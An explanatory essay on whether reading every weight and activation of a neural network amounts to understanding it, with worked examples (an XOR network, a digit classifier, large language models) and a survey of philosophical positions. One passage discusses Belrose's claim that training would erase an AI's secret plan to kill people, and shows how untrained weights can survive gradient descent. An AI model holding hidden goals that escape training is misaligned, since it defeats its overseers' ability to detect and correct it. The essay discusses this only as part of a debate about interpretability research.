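# Superinterpretability: whether reading every value in a neural network explains it to a person

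## What can be read inside a neural network

"Superinterpretability" is a label for the claim that neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, are already fully interpretable because anyone who has one can read every number in it. The word has no settled definition in the literature. Critics of the claim answer that people reason in concepts, such as "stripe" or "late payment", and that a list of numbers explains nothing to them. Judging this dispute requires some knowledge of what the numbers are and how a network computes an output from them.

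### Nodes, weights and training

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The list that goes in describes whatever the network is working on, and each entry in it is an input feature: the brightness of one pixel, say, or a person's age. The calculation happens in small units that go by the name of nodes, or neurons. A node takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant that belongs to the node, its bias. It then applies a simple fixed rule to the sum and passes on the result, which is the node's activation. In symbols, a node with n inputs computes

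a = f(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the bias and f is the fixed rule. A common choice for f is ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so that ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0.

Nodes are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the input features, each later layer works on the activations of the one before it, and the last layer gives the output. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from input to output. The layers in between are called "hidden" because they are neither input nor output, but their activations can be printed out as easily as any other value. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. In a finished network, they stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change. A full readout is the complete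 list of weights, biases, input values and activations for a given input.

The word "neural" comes from a simplified model of the human neuron that McCulloch and Pitts proposed in 1943. Jurafsky and Martin (2020) point out in *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* that the modern use in language processing no longer draws on this biological inspiration. Each node computes a sum and applies a rule to it.

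In almost every network of practical use, the weights start as random numbers and are adjusted by a training program rather than picked by a person. The program runs a forward pass on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and works out for each parameter whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. This method is called gradient descent. Suppose raising one weight by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.002. The slope is then 0.2, and with a step size of 0.1 the program lowers that weight by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. It does the same for all the other parameters at once, and repeats the procedure over a great many examples.

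According to Gyges in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, people know the mathematics of a network, the training method and the goal of the training, because somebody had to write each of them as code. They do not know in advance what the training will put into the weights. To find out, engineers have to reverse-engineer the network they built.

### A network of three nodes

Some networks are small enough for a person to choose the weights by hand. Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is either 1 (on) or 0 (off), with two hidden nodes and one output node:

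h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

All four weights going into the hidden nodes are 1. The second hidden node has a bias of −1, and the other two biases are zero. The output node adds up its inputs with weights of 1 and −2, without a ReLU. The network has only four possible on/off inputs, so its whole behaviour fits in a table.

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | x1 + x2 − 1 | h2 | y = h1 − 2·h2 |
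|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, and how the network computes this is also easy to explain. The first hidden node counts the inputs that are on, and the second responds only when both are. The output node takes the count and subtracts two when both inputs are on. A staircase light with a switch on each floor can follow the same pattern, since it is lit when one switch is up and the other is down.

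This function is called "exclusive or", or XOR, and it matters in the history of the field because a network without hidden nodes cannot compute it. A single output node that adds up its inputs would compute y = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b. The first row of the table forces b to be 0, and the two middle rows then force both weights to be 1. The last row therefore comes out as 2 instead of 0. *Learning Internal Representations*, a textbook chapter on hidden units, traces the problem to the fact that the inputs with the least in common have to produce the same output. "Both off" and "both on" differ in every position, yet both must give 0. The chapter adds that the difficulty would vanish if the input included a third number that was 1 whenever the first two were both 1. Here h2 supplies that number, so it can be named "both", and a person who knows the name can follow the rest of the calculation without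 looking at the table.

For any one input, a full readout of this network has fourteen numbers: nine parameters (counting the two zero biases), two input values and three activations. A person can read them all at a glance, redo the forward pass in a few seconds, and state in one sentence what the network does, so there is little room to dispute that reading every value explains this network.

Even in this network, a person had to notice a pattern in the fourteen numbers and describe it as "exactly one input is on". The numbers don't contain that description, and it holds only within limits. If both inputs are 0.5, then h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and the output is 1, although neither input is fully on. More fully, the output equals x1 + x2 when that sum is between 0 and 1, and 2 minus the sum when it is 1 or more. Anyone who can read the formulas can work this out and see when the simpler description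 is safe to use.

This network is also easier to understand because somebody designed it for a purpose. *Breaking Through*, a set of university lecture notes on multi-layer networks, notes that in 1969 a person who knew the target function could set the weights of an XOR network by hand, but there was no broadly effective way to train one. The designer of such a network knows from the start what each node is for, while training produces a working network without that knowledge.

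### A network that reads digits

A standard exercise for beginners is to train a network to recognise handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, which gives 784 input features. Fidle's *Simple classification with DNN*, a course notebook from the French research organisation CNRS, rescales each pixel's brightness from a range of 0 to 255 to a range of 0 to 1. The digit classifier in CentraleSupélec's *First steps in Keras* takes in the same 784 numbers as one long row. A simple network for this task could have one layer of 128 hidden nodes, each connected to every pixel, followed by ten output nodes, one for each digit. The digit with the highest output is the network's answer.

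The parameters are easy to count.

| Layer | Weights | Biases | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden (128 nodes) | 784 × 128 = 100,352 | 128 | 100,480 |
| Output (10 nodes) | 128 × 10 = 1,280 | 10 | 1,290 |
| Total | 101,632 | 138 | 101,770 |

This network is small by current standards, and a laptop runs it in a fraction of a second. The forward pass uses every weight once, so each new image takes 101,632 multiplications. At five seconds each, which is quick for decimals, a person with pencil and paper would need about 141 hours, or nearly six days without a break, for the multiplications alone. Skipping the black pixels, which have a value of zero, would cut this to about 28 hours for an image with 150 pixels that are not black.

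Reading the numbers in a network is less work than calculating them, but there are many to read. The full readout for one image contains 102,692 numbers: 101,770 parameters, 784 pixel values and 138 activations. Printed at 500 numbers per page, it would fill a little over 200 pages. For a second image, the parameters would stay the same, and only the 922 pixel values and activations would need to be read again.

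Suppose someone does the whole calculation and the output for "7" is the highest. Having checked every step, they can be certain that the network's answer is 7. If asked why it is 7 and not 1, they could truthfully say that the sum at the output node for 7 was larger than the sum at the node for 1, and list the 128 products that went into each. Naming h2 was easy, but they may be unable to name these hidden nodes, because a trained node's number need not correspond to anything a person has a word for.

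It is also impossible to list the classifier's output for every possible image. The XOR network has only four possible on/off inputs, but even if the pixels of a digit image could only be black or white, there would be 2 to the power of 784 possible images, a number with 237 digits. Any general statement about what the classifier does therefore has to rest on something else, for example a pattern in the weights or a sample of images.

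### Language models, and who can see their numbers

A large language model is a network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is first trained to predict the next token in a text, and further training shapes how it answers questions and carries out tasks. Its layers are more complex than those of the digit classifier, but they too consist of stored numbers that the computer multiplies, adds and puts through fixed functions.

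One current example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company's page for the model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, about 27 million times as many as the digit classifier has. A person reading out one parameter per second would need nearly 89,000 years to finish.

No single forward pass uses all of the model's parameters. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card gives the earlier model's specifications. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and much of the network consists of 896 blocks known as experts. It selects 16 of them for each token, so it uses 104 billion parameters at a time. At one multiplication per parameter and five seconds per multiplication, a person would spend about 16,500 years on a single token.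 An answer is usually hundreds of tokens long, and the selection of experts can change from one token to the next.

To account for the exact text a language model writes, a readout must also include the result of each random choice of token, which a readout of the digit classifier did not need. As Gyges notes, each word of a poem that a model writes depends on the user's message, the words so far, the model's parameters and "a small random factor", because programs commonly draw the next token at random from the more likely candidates.

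Who can see all this depends on the developer. Moonshot AI has made K3.1 Pro an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November. The French company Mistral has done the same with Mistral Large 4, which has one trillion parameters. The download contains only the parameters, because activations are produced when someone runs the model on a particular input. Anyone who can run the model can record every activation, but a model of this size requires servers of the kind found in data centres.

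The developer of a closed model does not release the weights. The public can send in text and get text back, but only the developer, or someone the developer lets in, could read out every value. Many of the most capable systems are closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces a ranking from 1 September 2026 in which the top four models were closed and the next four were open. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) likewise placed Kimi K3, at its release in July, behind closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

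Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open-weight models and found that none came with the account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Someone who downloads such a model can read every weight but cannot trace how training produced it.

The Algorithmic Bridge, a blog about AI, gives the example of a network that can name a hundred breeds of cat, whose files contain millions of decimal numbers and nothing that looks like a cat. The same post quotes the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who wrote that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by inspecting them one at a time, but that people can gain insight from studying where it succeeds and where it fails. Norvig rejects only reading the parameters one at a time, so a person might still learn something from them by other means. It remains an open question whether a full readout explains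 a network's output to a person or only records how the network produced it.

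## The claim that full visibility is already interpretability

The case that a full readout explains a network starts from the idea that someone who can see every part of a machine has nothing left to find out. *Interpreting opacity*, a talk in the University of Southampton's repository, starts from the observation that "we know everything that goes on within artificial neural networks", and presents it as puzzling that leading designers still describe their systems as opaque. A black box turns inputs into outputs without any sign of how it does so. Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, writes that networks are not literally black boxes, because the people who build them know too much about their architecture and workings.

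As an argument, the thought has four steps.

1. Anyone who holds the network can read every value in it.
2. Those values, together with the rules of arithmetic, fix the output.
3. Whoever has everything that fixes an output has an explanation of it.
4. So the network is already interpretable.

Steps 1 and 2 are about computers, and anyone with the right equipment can check them. Step 3 goes from facts about a computer to what a person understands, and most of the dispute is about that step.

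### Whether the values fix the output

Step 1 is true of open-weight models, but a customer who gets a strange answer from a closed model cannot read the activations behind it. A supporter can narrow the claim to say that a closed model is interpretable to its developer. This weakens the argument only a little, because the main question is whether reading the values explains anything to the people who can read them.

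Step 2 needs more repair, partly because a language model's output depends on random draws. Suppose a model gives "apple" a probability of 0.6, "banana" 0.3 and "cherry" 0.1. The program then draws a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.6 produces "apple", one from 0.6 to 0.9 produces "banana", and anything higher produces "cherry", so a draw of 0.72 produces "banana". The weights and activations determine the three probabilities but not the word. However, the draw normally comes from a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that only looks random. Anyone who has the seed can reproduce the draw, so a readout that includes the seed also determines the word.

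A less obvious problem is that the order of additions can change a sum, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00 and five copies of 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, the first addition gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00, and the same happens four more times. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.020 and then 1.02. A rival token with a score of 1.01 would beat the first total but lose to the second. Real processors keep more digits, but they split long sums among many units that work in parallel, and different chips or software versions may split them differently. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, so the rest of the answer can differ too.

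This matters to someone who recalculates an output on another machine. A log of the original run's activations already includes the rounding. Step 2 holds if the readout also includes the number format, the order of operations and the random draws.

People who deny that full visibility is interpretability still accept that the values are fully visible. *A Full Description of an LLM*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that warns against building superhuman AI, goes through the arithmetic of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The model's 126 attention layers, which let the calculation for one token draw on those for other tokens, have 570,425,344 parameters each. That is about 72 billion in all, less than a fifth of the model's total. Another page on the site, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*,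 answers "No". The two pages are consistent only if a person can have everything that fixes an output and still lack an explanation of it.

### From fixing an output to explaining it

Step 3 looks right for the XOR network, where a person who reads the fourteen numbers can then say what the network does. Whether it is right in general depends on what an explanation is, and philosophers have several competing theories about that. In its favour, it is hard to say what a person with a complete readout could be missing, since the readout contains every value and nothing else affects the output. If someone asks why the digit classifier answered 7, the printed pages contain every number that contributed to the answer.

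*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that full visibility is already interpretability. It describes a "Re-description Fallacy", the mistake of thinking one can settle questions about a language model's causal mechanisms by restating its work as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication (the bulk multiplying and adding that a layer does). A person can open a mechanical clock and watch the mechanism at work. In harder cases, such as the weather, the brain and neural networks, researchers learn about a mechanism through interventions, altering one part at a time and seeing what changes.

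The XOR network is small enough to show what an intervention adds. If someone forces the hidden node h2 to stay at 0, the output for "both on" goes from 0 to 2, and the other three rows of the table stay the same. So h2 handles the case in which both inputs are on. A supporter of step 3 can answer that the full readout already contained this result, since anyone with the weights can calculate the effect of any change to them. That is correct, but somebody still has to choose which changes to try. The digit classifier has 128 hidden nodes, and the number of ways to choose which ones to switch off has 39 digits. A person who knew what to look for could ignore nearly all of them, but the readout doesn't show what to look for.

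The developers of closed models are a good test case because they can read every value and have a record of the training. But Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

Gyges, who also admits not knowing what training puts into the weights, doubts that there is always something there to understand. If that doubt is right, a full readout might be the best possible account of some outputs. That would support a weaker claim than step 4, since the best possible account of an output can still fail to explain it.

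### One node and many

Some researchers think statements like Amodei's are false. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that experts do understand these systems, and that talk of black boxes is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". They object to applying what they call mysterianism, the idea that nobody can understand the human mind, to machines that engineers designed. In their view, experts know a network's structure because they built it, and they also know what it is for and which mathematical task it has to perform, which is to turn inputs into the desired outputs.

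This argument differs from the one about the full readout because it rests on knowledge of the design. It would be just as strong if nobody had ever printed out an activation. It supports step 3 indirectly, by denying that there is a deep gap between knowing the parts and knowing the whole. Guest and colleagues ask why, if experts understand one unit, anything should change when there are hundreds or thousands.

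Their example of a unit that everyone understands is logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for estimating a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − μ)/s))

Here x could be a borrower's number of late payments and p the chance of a default. The chance reaches one half when x equals μ, and s sets how gradually it rises. With μ = 3 and s = 1, three late payments give a chance of 50% and five give 88%. A node with a single input computes the same chances if its weight is 1, its bias is −3 and its fixed rule is the logistic function instead of ReLU. A bank clerk could learn in a few minutes what each number in the formula does.

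Guest and colleagues also answer the objection that large networks do surprising things. They reply that all computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", behave in ways that people cannot predict or control. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, follows equations that physicists know well, yet a tiny difference in how it starts soon leads to a very different swing. Physicists do not conclude from this that they fail to understand it. The reply is sound against people who treat unpredictability as proof of ignorance.

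Similar complaints are older than the current models. In a 2016 workshop talk, *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, Yarkoni found the "mysterian" view surprising because the people who expressed it often understood an enormous amount about the systems they studied. When the computer scientist Matt Welsh claimed that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work", a reply in CACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, asked what it would mean to understand one. Guest and colleagues think the confusion starts with the word "understanding", which has no technical definition in these debates and which companies can use to make their products seem mysterious.

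The weak point in this claim is the step from one unit to many. In the XOR network, the output node computes h1 − 2·h2. If someone changes the −2 to −1, the outputs for the four rows become 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the network computes "at least one input is on". If the output node ignores h1 and passes on h2, the network computes "both inputs are on". All three versions consist of the same kind of node, so a person could understand that kind of node perfectly and still not know which function a given network computes. A glance at the weights is enough to find out when the network has three nodes, but not when it has billions of weights.

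Larger networks have far more room for such differences. Mathematicians have proved that a network with one hidden layer and enough nodes can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy over a limited range of inputs, which a single node cannot do. Similarly, the laws that govern two colliding billiard balls also govern a gas of countless particles, but physicists had to develop statistical mechanics to learn how such large collections behave.

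### The level in the middle

A reply to the preprint from June 2026 uses neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description to locate the missing knowledge. An ordinary hand-coded chess engine shows how the levels differ.

| Level | Hand-written chess engine | Network trained to play chess |
|---|---|---|
| Computational: the task | Choose moves that lead to a win | The same, and the developers know it because they set the goal |
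| Algorithmic: the method | Look up stored positions, or try out moves to a certain depth and score the results | Training settles it, and researchers have to find out what it is |
| Implementation: the details | Program code and the processor that runs it | Weights, activations and arithmetic, all of them readable |

Suppose a person is playing the hand-written engine for money. Knowing that the engine is designed to win, or seeing its binary code, would help them very little. They would gain much more from knowing that it looks only three moves ahead, because they could then prepare a threat that takes four. If they knew that it relied entirely on stored positions, they could make a few odd moves early on to reach a position it has no entry for. Even someone with the source code would search it for facts like these, or play test games to find them.

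A full readout describes a network only at the implementation level. A developer who also knows the training goal has the computational level too, but may still be unable to say how many moves ahead the network calculates, or whether it looks ahead at all. Developers train the network on examples of good moves, but they do not specify a method for finding them.

Guest and colleagues accept that people fail to understand one thing about these networks, the data they store in compressed form. That concession extends to a network's algorithm, because one has to know the algorithm to know what has happened to the data. A chess network might reduce each position to a count of the pieces, with three points for a knight and five for a rook. Any two positions with the same pieces would then get the same score, even if the king were in danger in only one of them. Another network could learn from the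 same games and keep track of where the pieces stand.

The disagreement is partly about the word "understanding", and the reply accepts the preprint's use of it as legitimate. Even so, the preprint does not establish step 4, because experts could understand neural networks as a class of machine without any of them being able to tell a particular borrower why a network turned down the application.

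### Access that a training program can use

Nora Belrose, who has led interpretability research at the non-profit EleutherAI, also describes networks as transparent, but for a different reason. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) opposes a halt to AI development, partly on the grounds that AI systems are "white boxes" while brains are black boxes. Scanners pick up only coarse traces of brain activity, such as blood flow, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. But people have "full read-write access" to a network, and can analyse and manipulate it "at essentially no cost".

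The ability to write matters most here, because gradient descent works only if the training program can change every weight as well as read it. Nobody can do this to the brain of a child or a dog, so parents and trainers have to rely on rewards, punishments and examples. Belrose concludes that people have much better means of shaping an AI system's behaviour than they have ever had with a living creature.

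None of this implies that any person understands the network. Pope, who later wrote *AI is easy to control* with Belrose, replied to a critic that the white-box point has almost nothing to do with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms and concepts a network uses from its internals. Pope's point is that optimisation works better with access to the internals, even if the person running it has no idea how the system works. Belrose has doubted that any complete description of a language model could be intuitive, because it would be too complex to fit in a person's head all at once.

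Belrose does write that an AI system's thoughts are all "transparent" to gradient descent. In her view, training would almost surely weaken a secret plan to kill people, because gradient descent favours the simplest solution that performs well and such a plan would not improve performance. This is an unusual sense of "transparent", as the XOR network shows. Suppose the training examples never include the case in which both inputs are on. The node h2 then produces 0 on every example, so changing the weight between h2 and the output does not affect any of the answers. The slope for that weight is therefore zero, and plain gradient descent leaves the weight unchanged, whether it is −2 or 50. A person who reads the formulas can see that a weight of 50 would make the network output 52 when both inputs are on.

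In a large network, the program has the advantage instead. It can easily calculate billions of slopes, but for a person they are another list as long as the list of weights. So access that is good enough for training may not help a person understand the network at all, and a person may notice something that training on a particular set of examples would miss.

### Compiled programs, aircraft and Linux

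Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to the phrase "at essentially no cost". Someone walking past a dumpster that contains a suitcase full of money could take the money at no real cost, Byrnes wrote, but does not know it is there. Belrose replied that running gradient descent on a network costs almost nothing, and Byrnes then gave an example from software. Programmers write source code with named variables and comments that explain each part. A compiler translates it into binary instructions for the processor and normally drops the comments and most of the names. In Byrnes's example, a software engineer receives a one-terabyte compiled program and may do anything with it on a home computer, including looking at every bit and running it one instruction at a time. Byrnes predicted that most engineers would still call the program closer to a black box than a white one, and that few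 would expect to analyse it for free.

Belrose answered that the program is a white box in a minimal sense but is hard to reshape, whereas a developer can retrain a network with a trillion weights to do many different things. Byrnes thought that this changed the subject, and he is right that how easily a system can be changed is separate from how easily it can be understood. A sealed box with many knobs on the outside is easy to adjust but remains a black box. An old thermostat with a broken dial does only one thing, but a person can understand after half a minute's explanation how its metal strip bends with the heat and works a switch.

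By the end of the year, Byrnes wanted everyone to stop using both terms. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) offers two statements that both sides should be able to accept. The first is that people who train a language model can view all of its weights and activations and perform gradient descent on them, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. The second is that if a model reliably writes "apple" after a certain prompt, it might take decades of work to explain in a satisfying and intuitive way why it did not write "banana".

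Byrnes contrasts this with other things engineers build. If an aircraft tends to pitch left when the air pressure is unusually low, its designers can probably find out why fairly soon. If the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system reliably does something odd, its developers can often explain it within minutes.

The Linux kernel is a useful test of step 3. Its source code runs to tens of millions of lines, too many for anyone to read from beginning to end, but a kernel developer doesn't need to. The developer can use the names and comments to find the few hundred lines that deal with, say, a printer, and ignore the rest. Size alone therefore cannot be what makes a network hard to explain. In the digit classifier, every weight takes part in every forward pass and none has a label, which counts against the reply that a network is like Linux, interpretable in principle and merely very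 long. If Anyone Builds It makes a similar comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have said what each number in it meant.

The comparison with compiled programs also gives some hope that people can understand neural networks. Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for research on the internals of language models, notes that compiled operating systems can also be very large and that people often eventually understand them. A network's parameters are likewise a finite description of what it does, however many inputs it might receive. The site adds the condition "if we can somehow understand them", so it treats the parameters as material for an explanation that researchers still have to work out.

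"Decades" was a guess, and some questions have been answered sooner. By December 2024, researchers at the lab Transluce had recorded which texts most strongly activated each part of a small Llama model, and trained another model to summarise the results in English. They asked Llama whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it wrongly answered 9.11. According to If Anyone Builds It, some of the strongest activations had summaries about dates, the attacks of 11 September or Bible verses, and in dates and Bible verses 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Anyone with the model could have read those activations from the start, but the numbers became useful only once the researchers had connected them with things people have words for. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but pointed out that the same repair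 would have been trivial in a five-line program.

### Who benefits from the black box

The writer Eryk Salvaggio suspects that companies have their own reasons for calling their models mysterious. In Cybernetic Forests' *The Black Box Myth*, he argues that the AI industry treats what it does not know about its models as evidence that the industry is right, that people should fear AI, or that nobody can regulate it properly. He says people do know why models write what they do, because the text comes from patterns in the training data. In the longer version, Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth*, he concedes that Amodei is describing a real black box, the inner workings of the connected neurons.

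With that concession, Salvaggio's position is compatible with the view that a readout does not explain the mechanism. "It's the data" is a reasonable answer to someone who imagines that the model has private motives, but it does not answer the question about "apple" and "banana", since the training data contained both words many times. A company's motive for saying that nobody understands its models does not affect whether the statement is true.

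Commercial interest can also favour the opposite message. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, addressed the "black box" problem in a briefing to the US president, and later repeated the passage in a submission to the UK Parliament. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the firm wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. The signatories included the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. A government that believed the statement would have had one less reason to regulate such models.

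The firm's statement that recent advances have resolved the problem implies that the numbers alone had left something unexplained. This conflicts with the argument from full visibility. Anyone who holds a network has always been able to read its weights, so if reading every value were enough, there would never have been a problem to resolve.

As a claim about progress, it was wrong. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this. Three years later, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still describes interpreting networks with billions of parameters as an unsolved problem. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had told the US Senate the same thing, later acknowledged under questioning that it was untrue. Carmack called the statement "clearly incorrect" and said he had not proofread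 it. Despite these personal admissions, Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

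## Access, transparency and simulation

Suppose a sorting office uses the digit classifier to read postcodes, and a parcel goes to the wrong town because the network classified a handwritten 1 as a 7. A clerk gets a printout of every weight, bias and pixel value and works through the forward pass by hand. The multiplications alone take about eighteen working days. The clerk makes no mistakes and confirms that the output for 7 is the highest.

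Whether the clerk now understands the error depends on what "understanding" means. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers often called a model interpretable without saying what they meant, and argued that any such claim should specify a definition. "We can see everything" can mean that nobody is hiding the numbers, that a person can follow the calculation, that each part means something to that person, or that somebody knows the method the network uses. Only some of these are true in the clerk's case.

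### Secrecy, training and scale

*Seeing without knowing*, an article on holding algorithms to account, points out that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why a person may be unable to tell how an algorithm reached its result. The owner may keep the system secret, or the person may lack the training to read code or mathematics. The algorithm may also work in a way that does not suit human reasoning, because it adjusts a huge number of quantities at once and none of them has to mean anything to a person.

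A full readout removes the secrecy. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) also treats restricted access as a source of opacity unrelated to the nature of the model. A short lesson gives the clerk the necessary training, since the work only involves multiplying, adding and turning negative numbers into zero. The mismatch with human reasoning remains after eighteen days of work.

It makes little practical difference whether the remaining obstacle lies in the network or, as a supporter of the superinterpretability claim could say, in the clerk. Nobody can hear a whistle at 30,000 hertz, whether we attribute this to the whistle or to the human ear. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use "opacity" both for a property of AI systems and for the situation of the humans who deal with them.

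### Following every step

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and do every calculation "in reasonable time". The XOR network easily meets this definition. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, so a lenient reading might allow eighteen days for the digit classifier, but nobody could accept 16,500 years for one token from Kimi K3.

A small neural network can be simulatable when a large linear model is not. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, without any hidden nodes. With 10,000 inputs, at five seconds per multiplication, a person would need about 14 hours to work out one prediction, while the XOR network takes a few seconds. For this reason, Lipton denies that linear models, lists of rules or decision trees are interpretable by nature, although many people assume that such simple types of model are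 interpretable and neural networks are not.

A model can also be large but take little work to run. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. If every case goes through 20 questions and each answer leads to a different next question, the tree contains more than a million questions. A person could follow one case through it in a few minutes and still not know what the rest of the tree does.

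The clerk, having followed one image, is in a similar position. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that tracing one path from input to output does not make a whole system transparent. If it did, a program would count as transparent even if the only path anyone could trace led straight to an error message. Requiring a person to trace every path doesn't help either, because there are far too many possible images. Creel concludes that a person needs to know how the parts work together, because this allows them to predict what the system will do with inputs nobody has tried.

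### Taking the printout away

*One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a forum post, criticises simulatability for a different reason. If a program were interpretable only when people could step through its decisions in reasonable time, no program that outperforms people could be interpretable. The post's example is Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to try out many possible continuations and concentrate on the promising ones. Anyone who could run a strong version in their head would play as well as the program. Nobody can do this, although the method is easy to explain.

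The post therefore distinguishes decision simulatability from theory simulatability. Decision simulatability means that a person can step through the procedure and arrive at the same output for any input. Theory simulatability means that a person who has studied the algorithm for a few hours could then run it from memory with only a pen and blank paper, given enough paper and time. Monte Carlo tree search passes this second test, even though working through one example by hand takes a very long time.

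The clerk can calculate the output for any image, but only with the printout on the desk, because nobody can memorise 101,770 parameters in a few hours. Someone who has studied the XOR network needs to remember only "count the inputs that are on, and subtract two if both are".

The test is too harsh on some things that people understand well. A tax official knows what a table of tax rates is for, but may not be able to write it out from memory. A fairer version, which the clerk would also fail, would let people keep any list of numbers as long as they could say what each entry stands for.

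### Knowing what the parts mean

Lipton calls this decomposability, which requires an intuitive explanation for every input, parameter and calculation. A linear credit-scoring model can be decomposable, since the weight on "number of late payments" measures how strongly late payments affect the score. If the bank renamed the inputs x1 to x40, the model would no longer be decomposable, even though every number stayed the same. In the digit classifier, the inputs and calculations are easy to explain, but the weight between one pixel and one hidden node is not.

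Even a weight with a clear label can mislead. Lipton notes that vaccination can be linked to either higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether a model also includes age. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 old people and 200 of 1,000 young people are vaccinated, and that the vaccine halves everyone's risk, from 20% to 10% for the old and from 2% to 1% for the young. Then 82 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu (80 old and 2 young), but only 56 of the 1,000 unvaccinated people do (40 old and 16 young). A model given only vaccination status will assign it a weight that raises the predicted risk. If the model also includes age, the weight will lower it. Someone who read the first weight exactly could still wrongly conclude that the vaccine makes flu more likely.

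According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), the philosopher Paul Humphreys came to describe deep networks as having "representational opacity". Part of the idea is that their internal representations have features that match no familiar concept in language. A person who reads the value of such a feature still has no word for what it represents.

### Knowing all the relevant elements

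Humphreys's earlier and better-known notion of opacity is about processes. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of them. Humphreys was thinking of computer simulations, whose steps are too fast and complex for any group of people to reproduce. The blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* treats Burrell's mismatch of scale as a variant of this idea.

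Whether reading the values removes this opacity depends on which elements are relevant. Beisbart (2021) complains in *Opacity thought through* that Humphreys does not make clear which ones are. One could divide the digit classifier's run into two elements, the hidden layer and the output layer. Their results are 138 numbers that anyone can look up, so the process would hardly be opaque. One could also divide the run into 101,632 multiplications, but it is doubtful that all of them are relevant.

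Durán and Formanek, two other philosophers, proposed a more definite version. In Beisbart's summary, a computation is opaque if people cannot check by hand that it is correct. By this standard, the digit classifier's answer is no longer opaque after the clerk's work, but no clerk could do the same for a large language model.

In a thought experiment by Beisbart, "super-scientist Susan" knows all the relevant details of the computations in a simulation and has checked every one. Beisbart thinks she may still not grasp how they are connected, or be able to say what would have happened if something had been different.

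The point about connections applies only partly to the clerk, who did each sum and can list the numbers that went into it, but the point about differences applies fully. The parcel's sender might ask whether the network would have answered 1 without the short stroke at the top of the digit. The clerk's sheets don't contain the answer, though the clerk could calculate it. Changing one pixel requires up to 1,408 new multiplications, or nearly two hours of work, and testing each of the 784 pixels separately would take about 1,500 hours.

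A computer could run all these tests quickly. Beisbart considers this reply for climate simulations and answers that new runs take a lot of computer time. Beisbart also argues that a process is opaque if such questions are difficult to answer, even if people can eventually answer them. Computer time hardly matters for a small digit classifier, but each run adds only one more answer to a list. Beisbart accepts that people can learn from many runs what to expect, though usually only in rough terms, such as whether a quantity will go up or down.

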